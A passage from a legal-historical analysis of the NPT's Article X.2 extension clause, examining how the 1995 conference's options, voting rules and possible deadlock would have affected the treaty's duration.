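This exposes a weakness in Graham's position. If a failed conference had ended the parties' power to decide, the treaty would have continued permanently without a majority having chosen that. The power could have survived only because the parties still had a decision to take, which is the central claim of the case for provisional force. Graham's formula depends on that claim, but he never argued for it.

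The NPT would probably have stayed in force after a deadlock. Article X.2 has no end date, both the English and the French texts refer to a treaty that continues, and the American negotiators drew the same conclusion from similar language in 1967. It is less certain that a majority could still have chosen a fixed period afterwards, and this may have depended on whether the conference had closed or only paused. The case for lapse is weaker, but the word "extended" suggests a limit, and a lawyer who considered the clause obscure could point to a drafting record in which the two governments abandoned "unlimited duration" and never publicly stated what would replace it if the parties disagreed.

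### Opinion on the eve of the conference

Specialists preparing for the 1995 conference did not generally take the treaty's survival for granted. About 30 of them met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in February 1993, at a workshop organised by Harvard University and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. *Preparation for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty Extension Conference in 1995* (Chrzanowski 1993), a summary of the discussion, warns that some technically advanced states might reconsider their decision not to develop nuclear weapons if the conference decided on "no extension" or a very short one. But its list of the options under Article X includes only forms of extension. The participants evidently thought the conference could end without an extension, but the summary does not explain what the treaty's legal status would then be.

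Bunn's article has a similar tension. He wrote that if the parties did not extend the NPT in 1995, its bargain "would be lost", which sounds as if the treaty would lapse. But he named only two ways a majority could end the treaty for everyone, and a failure to decide in 1995 was not among them. The two were a short extension in 1995 and a refusal to renew at the end of a later period. He had developed these points in studies with Charles Van Doren in 1991 and 1992, and he thanked Graham, among others, for comments on earlier versions of the article.

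Much of the other legal writing was about how the parties might extend the treaty. Bunn and Van Doren (1992) discussed the choice between forms of extension in *Two Options for the 1995 NPT Extension Conference Revisited*. In March 1995, Bunn and Rhinelander (1995) asked what the options were in the subtitle of *Extending the NPT*. Adolfo Taylhardat presented a Venezuelan proposal in *NPT* (1995). Lawyers had good reason to concentrate on extension, because deadlock would not matter if a proposal could attract 90 votes.

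Roland Timerbaev, who had asked the Americans about a deadlock in December 1967, was still worried in 1994, by then a retired Soviet and Russian ambassador. That year he warned in the Russian journal *Yaderny Kontrol* that the parties might fail to extend the treaty and that it could lose its legitimacy, as PIR Center's *Yaderny Kontrol* (2025) recounts. A treaty can lose legitimacy, which is a political danger, without lapsing. Some specialists quoted in the same anniversary issue went further. One credited the 1995 decision with removing the risk of a "legal vacuum", and another with protecting the treaty against "mechanical non-extension". Both phrases assume that the treaty could have ended because nobody acted, but the specialists were looking back after 30 years, and neither quotation includes a legal argument.

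Governments also treated the meaning of the clause as unsettled. The UN General Assembly's *General and complete disarmament* (1994) includes resolution 49/75 F, which invited the parties to submit their legal interpretations of Article X.2 and their views on the available options. The Secretary-General was to compile the replies as a background document for the conference. The United Nations' *Documents Issued at the Conference* (1995) lists no compilation under that description, although some governments sent letters whose titles do not reveal their subject. The General Assembly could not have settled the correct interpretation itself, because its members included states outside the NPT and only the parties can agree on an authoritative reading of their treaty.

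Nigeria nevertheless told the preparatory committee in January 1995 that this resolution had settled the question of legal interpretation. Its delegate may have meant that governments had heard enough about the law and should move on to a political decision. By then Nigeria was no longer speaking of expiry in that debate. The delegate said the NPT had "a continuing role to play" for as long as nuclear weapons existed, and favoured extending it, possibly for a series of renewable fixed periods. Peter Goosen, a South African delegate, said in an interview that Nigeria had also asked for a legal analysis of the extension options at the committee's third session, which led South Africa to present one at the fourth (Welsh 1995, *Delegate Perspectives on the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference*). In the same collection, Dhanapala said that all delegations had wanted to extend the treaty and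 that Article X.2 permitted three options. His account agrees with Shaker's about what the conference could do, and neither covers what would have happened if it had done nothing.

Later practice can settle a treaty's meaning only if it shows that the parties agree. Before the conference, one party had spoken of expiry and later of a continuing role, another had described a limited first term, and others had only argued for the extension they preferred. These statements fall far short of an agreement about what a deadlock would mean for the treaty, so nobody could have relied on them if the conference had failed.

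Speaking for the United States at the January meeting, Graham told the committee that achieving indefinite extension was one of the major objectives of American foreign policy. By his 1989 reasoning, a deadlock would have left the treaty in force with no end date, which was close to what Washington wanted. But the treaty's survival would then have depended on a disputed reading of one paragraph, and any government that wanted to escape its obligations could have cited the opposite reading. Graham had recognised in his article that an explicit decision was worth more. He wrote that giving the treaty an unlimited duration would send the strongest possible signal that the parties would not tolerate the further spread of nuclear weapons.

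## What each extension option would have meant

A vote by 90 states for any of the options in Article X.2 would have settled that the NPT remained in force after May 1995, but not necessarily for how long. Indefinite extension had no end date. A fixed-period extension had one, but the treaty did not provide for what came afterwards. A rolling extension needed a way to move from one period to the next, which the treaty also lacked. *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995), a report on the conference by the disarmament group ACRONYM, points out that the text did not specify how the different options would operate.

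The most systematic attempt to fill these gaps is the opinion that the Office of the Chief State Law Adviser of South Africa completed on 27 December 1994. Du Preez (2026), who handled the NPT at the South African foreign ministry at the time, describes its origin in *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference*. In September 1994, two proposals emerged from the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing states, to extend the treaty by rolling 25-year periods, one with a vote of the parties and the other without. The chair of the preparatory committee then asked South Africa to analyse the options.

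### Indefinite extension and a single fixed period

The South African advisers saw no difficulty in the word "indefinitely". The treaty would have had unlimited duration, ending only if every party withdrew or all agreed to terminate it. No later conference would have had to act to keep it in force, so no later deadlock could have ended it. A majority that later regretted the decision could not have reversed it.

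If the conference chose a single fixed period, that period could be any length. The advisers thought the treaty's purpose and its practical arrangements, such as IAEA safeguards, should guide the choice. According to du Preez, the periods that states supported in early 1995 ranged from a single five years to rolling periods of 25, so the next date on which the treaty could end would have fallen between 2000 and 2020. If the parties did nothing before a single period ran out, the treaty would end automatically.

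The best argument that the treaty would have survived a deadlock in 1995 is that Article X.2 sets a date for a conference, not an end date for the treaty. A decision to extend the treaty until 2020 would have set an end date. Graham, who argued that the treaty would continue if the 1995 conference failed, accepted that it would end after a single fixed period. On his reading, extending the treaty for one more period would have left it less secure than failing to agree.

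Some members of the Non-Aligned Movement proposed extending the NPT for only two years if governments had not achieved a comprehensive test ban, a treaty against all nuclear test explosions, by 1995. They wanted to force the nuclear powers to negotiate one. Bunn, who doubted that a second extension conference would be legal, warned that the NPT could then end in 1997. He also expected some states to use the two years to plan for nuclear weapons of their own, in case the treaty stopped binding their rivals.

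The parties could have tried to save the treaty before a fixed period ran out, but probably not by a simple majority. They could have tried to amend Article X.2, but an amendment was open to a veto and would have bound only the states that ratified it, so the treaty would presumably have expired for the rest. They could also have negotiated a new treaty. Either way, a state could have escaped its obligations by waiting for the fixed period to end.

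### Could a second conference have extended the treaty again?

In January 1995, Venezuela's delegate, Adolfo Taylhardat, proposed what Venezuela considered an easier option, which was to extend the treaty for 25 years, with review conferences every five years and another extension conference at the end. The parties would then "have to take a new decision" under Article X.2, according to the NPT Preparatory Committee's *Summary Record of the 3rd Meeting* (1995). The clause would have applied again in 2020, as it had in 1995.

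The South African advisers had considered this idea, that Article X.2 could, in their words, "revitalise itself", and rejected it as too broad a reading. They could not see how the ordinary meaning of the words authorised a second conference with the same three choices. The clause requires a conference "twenty-five years after the entry into force of the Treaty", which can only mean 1995, and a conference in 2020 would have met fifty years after.

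Another objection, which the advisers did not raise, is that the drafters would have had little reason to mention "periods" as well as "period" if Article X.2 applied again whenever a fixed period ended. One period followed by a conference would then have had much the same effect as a series of periods with a vote between them.

Venezuela's reading has some appeal, because the drafters let a majority in 1995 choose one more period and may have assumed that a later majority would want the same choice. If all the parties had agreed to read the clause this way, their agreement would have counted in its interpretation. The advisers conceded that the parties' political will would determine the outcome. But if even a few states had objected, the parties would have reached 2020 with a treaty that had a definite end date and a conference whose power to change that date was in doubt.

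### Why "periods" might mean more than "period"

If "periods" simply means several periods in a row, it adds nothing to the clause. Bunn gave the example of the 1995 conference choosing two consecutive 25-year periods with no further vote. The second would have ended in 2045, as would a single 50-year period.

The South African advisers made the same observation about four periods of five years and one of 20. They added that an unlimited number of periods would have the same effect as indefinite extension. If the third option always amounted to one of the other two, the drafters would have had no reason to include it. The advisers concluded that the drafters must have meant the three options to differ in how the treaty would end. It would end when a single period ran out, whereas under indefinite extension it would end only if all the parties withdrew or under the general law of treaties.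 A series therefore needed at least two periods and some way of deciding, as each one ended, whether the next would begin.

Bunn and the advisers both looked to Italy's 1967 amendment for the drafters' intent, but they drew different lessons from it. The amendment would have renewed the treaty automatically for every party that had not given notice to leave. They had good reason to consult it, since Nielsen and Simpson (2004), citing work by Bunn and others, report that the drafters were thinking particularly of states such as Italy and West Germany when they wrote the extension clause.

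Bunn thought the drafters had replaced Italy's proposal for an easy exit by individual states with a collective power to end the treaty when a period ran out, a view he had developed with Charles Van Doren in studies that included their 1992 paper. He therefore read "periods" as permitting a series that renewed automatically until a later conference stopped it.

The advisers wrote that the drafters had deleted automatic extension and replaced it with a conference. This is closer to the text, since Article X.2 does not mention renewal. The idea of successive periods came from the Italian amendment, but the amendment is weak evidence that the periods in the final clause were meant to renew automatically. Despite their account of the drafting, the advisers accepted automatic renewal as one of two possible mechanisms.

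Both arguments also rely heavily on the presumption that drafters do not use superfluous words. But lawyers often write "person or persons" only to make sure a rule covers both one and several, and "period or periods" may have been written for the same reason. If so, the conference could have chosen any number of periods, but the plural would not have given it the power to insert votes between them.

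### The negative and positive mechanisms

The South African advisers accepted that they were adding something to the treaty and tried to add as little as possible. The mechanism had to work, be consistent with the other articles and intrude no more than necessary on the parties' sovereignty. They proposed using the review conferences that Article VIII.3 already provided for. At the conference near the end of each period, the parties would decide on the treaty's future by majority vote, as they would in 1995.

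There were two ways to frame that vote. Under a negative mechanism, which delegates came to call the green light, the next period would begin automatically unless a majority voted to stop it. Under a positive mechanism, which they came to call the red light, the next period would begin only if a majority voted for it.

The advisers considered both mechanisms legally possible and left the choice to political bargaining. To support the positive mechanism, they quoted Article X.2's phrase "whether the Treaty shall continue in force". But their quotation stops just before the word "indefinitely". The full phrase describes a choice between a permanent treaty and one extended for a limited time, not a recurring decision on whether the treaty should go on at all.

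Specialists had noticed the difference between the two mechanisms nearly two years earlier, at the Harvard and Livermore workshop of February 1993. The summary by Chrzanowski lists four options:

1. Indefinite extension.
2. One fixed term. Mexico had raised the possibility of 10 to 15 years.
3. Successive fixed terms, perhaps of 25 years each, which would follow one another indefinitely unless a majority voted against extension at the end of a term.
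4. One fixed term, with the understanding that the parties could approve another before it ended.

The workshop's participants thought the third option, a negative mechanism, might attract a much broader consensus than indefinite extension because it could keep the treaty in force indefinitely while giving the parties a collective way to end it. The fourth option would have required a positive step at the end of each term. Many developing countries argued that the treaty allowed this option, but according to the summary, lawyers "can—and undoubtedly will—argue" about whether those countries were right.

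The fourth option closely resembles both Venezuela's plan for a second extension conference, which the South African advisers thought had no basis in the treaty's text, and the positive mechanism, which they accepted. Those two plans differ only slightly. Under Venezuela's plan, the parties in 2020 would again have had all the choices in Article X.2, including indefinite extension, whereas under the positive mechanism they could only have approved or refused a further period that the 1995 conference had already provided for. Under either plan, the treaty would have lapsed if no proposal to continue it had won a majority.

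ACRONYM credits Bunn with first proposing a 25-year rolling extension, but Graham had already outlined a version in 1989. Under his version, 25-year periods would follow one another without limit, as long as the parties met before each new period and certified that the treaty deserved to continue. This is a positive mechanism, although he did not use the term. He did not explain what would happen if the parties met but could not agree to certify. His rule that the treaty continues until the parties agree otherwise would not obviously have helped, because he had made certification a condition of the next period.

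### A deadlock in 2020

Suppose the 1995 conference had chosen two 25-year periods, starting on the treaty's anniversary in March 1995, and the parties had met in 2020 to vote on the second. A majority of the 191 parties would have been 96. If 85 had voted to continue the treaty and 60 to end it, while 46 abstained or stayed away, neither side would have had a majority.

| Decision in 1995 | When the treaty next faces an end | Result of the 2020 deadlock |
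|---|---|---|
| Indefinite extension | Never | No effect |
| One period of 50 years | 2045 | No effect, as there is no vote in 2020 |
| Two periods of 25 years, no mechanism | 2045 | No effect, as there is no vote in 2020 |
| Two periods of 25 years, negative mechanism | 2020 | The treaty continues until 2045 |
| Two periods of 25 years, positive mechanism | 2020 | The treaty lapses in 2020 |

Under the positive mechanism, the treaty would have ended even though more states voted to keep it than to end it. Under the negative mechanism, if 90 states had voted to end the treaty and only 40 to continue it, with 61 abstaining or absent, it would still have continued until 2045. Both mechanisms require a majority of all the parties, so states that do not vote in effect count toward ending the treaty under a positive mechanism and toward continuing it under a negative one.

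The negative mechanism would have protected the treaty only while another period remained. If the conference had chosen just two 25-year periods, the treaty would have lapsed in 2045, as it would have after a single 50-year period. Only an unlimited series of periods would have avoided this. That option would have been close to indefinite extension, except that a majority could have ended the treaty at the end of each 25-year period.

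The events of 2020 show another weakness of the positive mechanism. The tenth review conference was due that spring, but governments postponed it because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and it did not meet until August 2022. Du Preez writes that under a rolling extension the parties would have had to agree on another period at that conference, and that this "may have been impossible". A 25-year period that began in 1995 would have run out in 2020, two years before the delegates met. The treaty would have continued into a second period without a meeting under a negative mechanism, but under a positive one it would have lapsed unless the parties had found another way to vote. They might well have done so with so much at stake, but the 1995 decision would have needed to allow for such a vote.

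Shorter periods would have created more of these occasions. In February 1995, du Preez recommended that South Africa support 15-year periods, with a positive vote needed to begin each new one. The first vote would have come in 2010, when the review conference succeeded. The second would have been due in 2025, when no review conference met. In his memorandum, he described the plan as extending the treaty "in perpetuity", which some delegates took to mean indefinite extension. The plan had no final end date, but a single failed vote would have ended the treaty.

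### Creating a mechanism without an amendment

Article X.2 does not provide for either mechanism, so a conference that adopted one would have risked amending the treaty by a simple majority. The South African advisers raised this risk themselves. They answered that the clause lets the parties choose several periods, and that this option would be useless if the parties could not put it into effect. They concluded that the power to choose it must include whatever is strictly necessary to make it work.

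That answer depends on the claim that "periods" requires a mechanism, but Bunn's example shows that two periods can follow each other without a vote. The advisers' solution also gives review conferences a power over the treaty's duration that Article VIII.3 does not mention.

Bunn's justification was narrower. If the 1995 conference chose automatic renewal and authorised a later conference to stop it, the 1995 conference would already have made the basic decision to extend the treaty. The later conference would "only call a halt", so it would not be a second extension conference. This reasoning fits the negative mechanism well but is much less convincing for the positive mechanism, because the later vote would itself have started the next period, which is hard to distinguish from extending the treaty.

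The two mechanisms would also have had different results if a state had successfully challenged them. Under a negative mechanism, the parties would have lost the power to stop the series, so the treaty would have run through all the periods chosen in 1995. The result under a positive mechanism would have been harder to resolve. One could argue that the periods then followed each other without a vote, or that only the first was valid because nobody had the power to start the second. Under the second argument, the treaty would have lapsed after the first period even if a majority had voted to continue.

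The advisers wrote that these doubts could be removed if all the parties accepted their interpretation, which would then be valid under Article 31(3)(b) of the Vienna Convention, the rule on later practice. They called this "change" through practice, an unfortunate word for a rule about interpretation. A decision at the conference would also fit better under Article 31(3)(a), the rule on later agreements, since in 1995 there was no practice of holding such votes. The choice between the two paragraphs makes little difference to how much agreement is needed. In its later work on the subject, the International Law Commission cited the jurist James Crawford's view that "agreement" means the same in both.

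The agreement had to include all the parties, while choosing among the options needed only 90 votes. If the conference had adopted a rolling extension by 90 votes to 88, the choice of several periods would have been valid under Article X.2. But the 88 states could still have denied that the voting mechanism was part of the treaty, and the dispute would have become urgent near the end of the first period.

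### Conditional extension

Some states wanted the treaty's future to depend on what the nuclear powers did. Uganda told the NPT Preparatory Committee in January 1995 that the treaty's duration and any later extensions should be explicitly linked to progress in nuclear disarmament, beginning with a test ban. It also wanted renewal to be conditional on legally binding security assurances for non-nuclear states. Indonesia said the 25-year provision had been intended to link the treaty's duration to disarmament. By April, South African officials treated conditional extension as a separate option. Du Preez reproduces a chart that Peter Goosen used to brief his government. It includes fixed periods for which each review conference would set and review specific conditions, such as progress towards disarmament.

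Graham argued that substantive conditions would have required an amendment, because Article X.2 let a majority decide only how long the treaty would last. The word "fixed" also supports his view, though he did not rely on it, because a period that ends early if governments miss a disarmament target does not have a fixed length.

His objection is weaker against a vote at the end of each period, because each state could have voted for its own reasons without adding a new obligation to the treaty. Bunn expected the parties to consider the nuclear powers' record under Article VI when deciding whether to stop the renewals. A rolling extension could therefore have given non-nuclear states much of the leverage they wanted from conditions. Graham himself proposed that the parties certify every 25 years that the treaty was working well. His proposal went about as far in this direction as his rule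 allowed, since it gave the parties a standard but let them judge whether the treaty met it.

A formal condition would also have raised the question of who decided whether it had been met. The plan for a two-year extension depended on a test ban "achieved in some form by 1997", in Bunn's words. Governments finished negotiating a test ban treaty in 1996, but it had not entered into force by the end of 1997. Some parties could have said that the condition was met and others that it was not. Article X.2 has no procedure for settling such a disagreement, so the parties could have ended up arguing again about whether the NPT was still in force.

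## How the majority rule could have produced no decision

Hardly any government wanted the NPT to end in 1995. Nabil Fahmy, an Egyptian diplomat who was vice-chairman of the conference's drafting committee, wrote in PIR Center's *Experts on the NPT Indefinite Extension* (2025) that no party did. In the same collection, the Russian scholar Ildar Akhtamzyan wrote that a relatively small group of opponents could have blocked any proposal. Both statements can be true because Article X.2 required a majority for one particular form of extension, and governments that agreed on extending the treaty disagreed about the form.

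### Ninety votes

Sources differ slightly on how many parties the treaty had. ACRONYM gives 179 in its main text, written some months later, but its executive summary gives 178, as does Dhanapala. The attendance record fits 178. The 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference's *Final Document* (1995) lists 175 participating states, and *Después de Nueva York la fragilidad de la no proliferación nuclear*, a Spanish account of the conference, names three absent parties: Kiribati and Somalia, which sent nobody, and Yugoslavia, which left its seat vacant.

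The threshold is 90 votes with either total. Du Preez puts it at 89, but that is exactly half of 178, one vote short of the majority that rule 30 of the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference's *Rules of Procedure* (1995) required.

North Korea attended but announced on 9 May that it would not take part in adopting decisions. That is presumably why Rauf and Johnson, in *After the NPT's Indefinite Extension*, count 174 states in the decision two days later. With North Korea not participating and three other parties absent, every proposal would have had four fewer votes available.

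Bunn had worried about much heavier losses. Writing when he expected about 170 parties, he put the threshold at 86 votes and assumed that 80 per cent of the parties would come, which was more than had attended earlier review conferences. The conference would then have had 136 states present, and 86 votes would have been 63 per cent of them. He concluded that supporters of any option needed at least 120 pledges beforehand. If 80 per cent of those states came and voted as promised, the option would receive 96 votes, ten more than it needed.

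The same calculation for 178 parties shows how quickly the required share rises as states stay away.

| Parties voting | Share of them needed to reach 90 |
|---|---|
| 178 | 51% |
| 175 | 51% |
| 142 (80% of the parties) | 63% |
| 120 | 75% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 89 | No decision possible |

High attendance largely removed this danger. Dhanapala attributes the turnout partly to the importance of the decision and partly to the venue, since many developing countries with small diplomatic services had missions in New York but could not easily send people to Geneva. The remaining danger was that the 175 states would divide their votes.

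### The three proposals

States had until six in the evening on Friday 5 May to submit proposals on extension, and three drafts arrived in time.

Canada submitted a short draft decision to extend the treaty indefinitely. The draft had 103 sponsors, including Canada, and eight more joined later, for a total of 111. The sponsors included every nuclear-weapon state except China. Venezuela, which had argued for a 25-year extension in January, was one of the eight.

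Mexico submitted its draft alone. The first version, Mexico's *Draft resolution* (1995) of 1 May, had a row of dots in place of the length of the extension. Most of the text was about what should accompany the extension. It called for review conferences every five years that would set specific goals, with deadlines where possible; a test ban treaty by 1996; negotiations to ban the production of nuclear material for weapons; and binding security assurances. Mexico then revised the draft. According to Dhanapala's account for UNIDIR, the version before the conference provided for indefinite extension together with a number of such measures.

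Indonesia submitted the third draft for itself and ten other states, among them Iran, Malaysia, Nigeria and North Korea. Ghana, Tanzania and Zambia joined later, bringing the total to 14. They proposed a rolling extension in 25-year periods, with a review and extension conference at the end of each. Malaysia's delegate argued that this would in effect have made the treaty indefinite while giving the parties a legal basis for reviewing the nuclear powers' conduct, according to the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference's *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995).

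The three drafts had 126 sponsors between them. The other 52 parties, including China, Egypt and South Africa, sponsored none. Some governments had favoured a single fixed period, but nobody submitted a draft proposing one.

### One ballot, secret or open

Governments began arguing about the voting procedure long before they had drafts to vote on. At the third session of the preparatory committee, in September 1994, Iran asked in what order the conference would take competing proposals and how consensus related to the majority rule. ACRONYM considers these legitimate questions, but reports that Western governments resisted them because they did not want to support the idea that there were several valid options. By the end of the fourth session, the committee had agreed on all the rules of procedure except rule 28.3, on the extension vote. A special meeting on 14 and 15 April, just before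 the conference opened, did not fully settle it.

Delegates agreed to put all the proposals on one ballot paper and vote on them at the same time, so that the order of submission would not matter. Dhanapala credits the Non-Aligned Movement with this idea and says it thwarted plans for an early vote on indefinite extension alone. In such a vote, a state that preferred 25-year periods could only have accepted or refused indefinite extension, without knowing whether it would get to vote on its own choice. The single ballot removed that pressure but made a first round without a majority more likely, because each state could support only one proposal.

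States could not agree on whether the ballot should be secret. Western and Eastern European governments wanted a roll call so that states would have to answer for their votes. Most Non-Aligned governments wanted secrecy to protect states and their representatives from what they called strong-arm tactics by the United States, France, Australia and others. ACRONYM reports that some capitals received diplomatic representations almost weekly, and that others spoke of offers or threats involving aid and trade. The ambassadors of Mexico and Venezuela, both long known for their work on nuclear issues, came under personal pressure as their governments moved towards the American position.

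One suggested compromise was to keep the early rounds secret and publish only the final vote. Some Non-Aligned delegates proposed voting on whether to hold a secret ballot, but the other side refused. ACRONYM says it refused because few of its members were confident of winning. US Vice President Al Gore told the conference that a secret ballot would undermine "the democratic spirit" of the process. Russia wanted to block all the rules until delegates settled this one, which would have prevented the conference from starting, but its allies talked it out of it.

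The conference therefore opened on 17 April, provisionally applying every rule except the one for its main decision. Dhanapala had until 26 April to find a solution, and on that day he told reporters that the two sides were "very strongly entrenched". The conference adopted its rules on 10 May, the day voting was due to begin. They required a written ballot but left its form open, and an appendix set out two procedures. Under procedure A, each ballot paper would carry the state's name, and the secretariat would publish how every state had voted. Under procedure B, the papers would carry no names, and the secretariat would publish only the totals.

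The choice between an open and a secret ballot on extension was procedural, so a majority of those present and voting could have decided it. That vote could not have deadlocked in the same way as the vote on extension, because abstentions would not have counted. But it could have affected the later result, since a secret ballot would have let a government that had promised its support under pressure break the promise unseen.

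### What rule 28 provided

Rule 28 required delegates to make every effort to reach consensus before voting on any substantive matter. If they failed to agree on extension, rule 28.3 set out the following steps.

1. If the conference had no consensus by Monday 8 May, the president would defer the vote for 48 hours and try to bring about an agreement.
2. Voting would begin on Wednesday 10 May. Each party would cast one vote, in favour of one of the proposals.
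3. If no proposal received 90 votes, the one with the fewest would drop out, and the parties would vote again on the rest.
4. The parties could consult between rounds, and sponsors could revise or withdraw their proposals. A new proposal could enter only if a majority of the Parties allowed it.
5. Voting would continue until one proposal had the required majority, and the conference could close only once it had taken the decision that Article X.2 required.

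The third step settled whether to start eliminating proposals after the first round or the second, which delegates had debated at length at the April meeting. Many assumed that a 25-year rolling extension was the second choice of many states but the first choice of few, so it might come last in the first round. Waiting until the second round would have let supporters of indefinite extension switch to it if they saw that they could not win. The final rule eliminated the lowest proposal from the first round onwards, so the most likely compromise could have been eliminated early.

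The fifth step prohibited the conference from closing without a decision, but it could not make 90 states agree on one. With three proposals on the ballot, two unsuccessful rounds would have left a single proposal. If that proposal had also fallen short of 90 votes, the rule, read literally, would have required the conference both to eliminate it, as the proposal with the fewest votes, and to continue voting with nothing left to vote on. The president could have avoided this by holding further ballots on the same proposal, but they would have helped only if some states had changed their votes.

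The ballot papers had no space for a vote against. A state that disliked every remaining proposal could only abstain or hand in an invalid paper, but either had the same effect as voting no.

Rule 28.3 also did not cover a tie for last place, although the rules for electing conference officers settled ties by a special ballot and then by drawing lots. Rule 28 referred to the UN General Assembly's voting rules for matters it did not cover, but did not specify which of them would apply here. Breaking a tie the wrong way might have eliminated the only proposal that could attract 90 votes.

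Admitting a new compromise proposal also required the consent of 90 states, which would have been hard to obtain if nothing else could win 90 votes. Revising a surviving proposal was easier, because its sponsors could rewrite it between rounds without anyone's permission. Indonesia's group, for example, could have lengthened the extension periods in its proposal or changed the vote to be held between periods. But revision depended on the sponsors, and supporters of a proposal that had dropped out no longer had a text of their own to revise.

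Two other rules gave opponents ways to interrupt the voting. Under rule 26, the conference had to decide any challenge to its competence to adopt a proposal before voting on the proposal itself. A government could have challenged Indonesia's draft this way, on the ground that Article X.2 did not allow later conferences to vote on the treaty's duration. Under rule 13, at least 90 parties had to be present for a decision on extension, and any party could demand a roll call. Repeated ballots could therefore have continued only while enough delegations stayed in New York, and the conference was due to end on 12 May, two days after the first ballot.

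### An invented vote

The following figures are invented. Suppose 175 states vote and all want to extend the treaty. In the first round, 78 choose indefinite extension, 52 choose a single period of 25 years, and 45 choose a rolling extension in 25-year periods. Nobody has voted to end the treaty, but no option has the required 90 votes.

Under rule 28.3, the rolling extension drops out, and the result depends on what its 45 supporters do next. If 30 of them move to indefinite extension and 15 to the single period, indefinite extension wins by 108 votes to 67. But if only 8 accept indefinite extension, 27 prefer the single period, and the other 10 dislike both and abstain, the vote is 86 to 79 and neither option has a majority of the Parties. The single period then drops out, leaving only indefinite extension on the ballot. It is still four votes short of a majority, so at least four of the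 other 89 states would have to support it.

A separate yes-or-no vote on each option could produce a different result. Suppose every state that prefers indefinite extension or the single period would accept the rolling extension as its second choice. With the second set of preferences, indefinite extension still receives 86 votes and the single period 79, but the rolling extension, which came last in the first round, receives all 175 and is the only option that can win.

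| Method | Indefinite | Single period | Rolling | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 78 | 52 | 45 | No decision |
| Run-off, 30 of the 45 move to indefinite extension | 108 | 67 | Eliminated | Indefinite extension |
| Run-off, 8 of the 45 move to indefinite extension and 10 abstain | 86 | 79 | Eliminated | No decision |
| Yes-or-no votes, same preferences as the row above | 86 | 79 | 175 | Rolling extension |

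Yes-or-no votes can give more than one option a majority. With the first set of preferences, indefinite extension would receive 108 votes and the rolling extension 175. The conference would presumably adopt whichever it voted on first, so Iran's question about the order of voting was important.

A run-off between two options nearly always produces a decision if everyone votes. With 175 votes, it fails only when the result is 88 to 87 or 89 to 86. Deadlock becomes a serious possibility when states refuse to choose between the last two options. Whether they refused would have depended partly on what they thought would happen to the treaty in a deadlock. A government that expected the treaty to lapse had a strong reason to accept its second choice. One that agreed with Graham that the treaty would continue anyway could safely hold out, especially if it wanted the treaty to be permanent.

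### How firm was the majority?

Support for indefinite extension grew steadily before the conference. Early Canadian and US surveys, cited by Bunn, found about 80 states in favour by late 1993. According to ACRONYM, people counting pledges just before the conference opened concluded there was a bare majority. Canada's draft had 111 sponsors, which on paper was 21 more than it needed.

Du Preez, who was on the South African delegation, doubts that all these signatures would have become votes. Many delegations told the South Africans privately that they had signed without instructions from their capitals. He thinks most Non-Aligned delegations would probably have voted for a 25-year extension with some form of renewal, or for the positive mechanism that South Africa had set out in January. If 14 of the original 103 signatories had done so, the draft would have received 89 votes and failed in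 the first round. If all 111 sponsors are counted, 22 would have had to vote that way for the same result.

He adds that the list was not public, and that many signatories would have abandoned it in a public vote. But the conference named every sponsor in its Final Document, and a government would have found it awkward to vote openly against a draft it had sponsored. Signatories were more likely to abandon the draft in a secret ballot. Malaysia's delegate, who would have preferred a secret ballot, told the conference on 11 May that he believed the outcome would have been different. Malaysia had sponsored the losing draft, so his statement is weak evidence of how other states would have voted, though the resistance to a secret ballot suggests that its opponents had some doubts too.

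Two advocacy groups, which du Preez calls the Campaign for the NPT and the Nuclear Age Foundation, surveyed delegations' statements and arrived at much lower figures. They estimated that between 63 and 73 delegations supported unconditional indefinite extension, while about 92 favoured alternatives or were undecided. These figures total 155 to 165, so they omit at least ten of the 175 delegations. Only 116 states spoke in the general debate, so the groups must have had little evidence about many of the others. They also counted undecided states with those that favoured alternatives, although an undecided state might well have voted for Canada's draft.

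The word "unconditional" explains part of the gap between the two counts. South Africa, for example, supported indefinite extension but wanted the conference to adopt disarmament and non-proliferation principles alongside it, and it did not sign Canada's list. A state with similar views could have signed the list and still not have counted as an unconditional supporter. Indefinite extension could therefore have had a majority even if the campaigners' figures were correct, because many of its supporters may have wanted something in return.

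Mexico's draft let those states vote for both. Dhanapala writes that it attracted many of Canada's co-sponsors, and that the result was therefore "not a foregone conclusion". But votes that moved from Canada's draft to Mexico's would still have been for indefinite extension. If Mexico's draft had come last, most of those votes would probably have returned to Canada's in the next round. If Indonesia's had come last, the run-off would have been between two versions of indefinite extension, and both could have fallen short of 90 votes only if the vote had been very close or many states had abstained.

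A first round without a majority was therefore quite possible, particularly in a secret ballot, but a lasting deadlock was much less likely. It would have required many sponsors of Canada's draft to switch to Indonesia's, and then either an almost even split in the run-off or enough states refusing to support either side.

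## What a deadlocked conference would have led to

Repeated failed ballots would have left the delegates short of time. Their rules did not let them close the conference without deciding on extension, but it was due to end on 12 May 1995, and 175 delegations could not have stayed in New York for long. They could have suspended the conference, looked for a temporary solution, or gone home and let each government draw its own conclusion about the NPT.

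### Suspending the conference

Suspending the conference would have been the easiest course. This was probably a procedural matter, so a majority of the states present and voting could have approved it, and a resumed session would have kept the conference's power to decide under Article X.2. Governments suspended another conference later that year, when the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree on new landmine rules in Vienna in October. It met again in Geneva the following January and April, and adopted the rules on 3 May 1996. That convention had no end date, however, so nobody doubted that it was in force during the break.

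The delegates would also have had to decide when to resume. The recess that Bunn had foreseen would have lasted until negotiators agreed on at least the scope and duration of a nuclear test ban. The UN General Assembly adopted the test ban treaty in September 1996, so a recess until then would have lasted sixteen months. China tested a nuclear weapon three days after the conference closed, and France began a new series of tests in September 1995. Dhanapala writes in his UNIDIR account that the undertaking to conclude a test ban early helped governments ignore those tests. During a recess without that undertaking, the tests would have given some states another reason to withhold their votes.

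Attendance could also have been a problem. *Extending the NPT?* (Onderco and Nuti 2020), a record of a 2018 meeting of former negotiators and historians, reports that barely half of the parties took part in the preparatory session of September 1994. With that turnout, a resumed conference could hardly have produced 90 votes for any proposal.

If the delegates had left without setting a date to resume, it would have been unclear who could call them back. Article X.2 does not name anyone to convene the conference. Graham inferred that the Depositaries had to convene it, because Article VIII gives them similar duties for review and amendment conferences. The same reasoning suggests that they would have been responsible for reconvening an unfinished conference, but no article explicitly gives them that duty.

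### A short extension or a joint declaration

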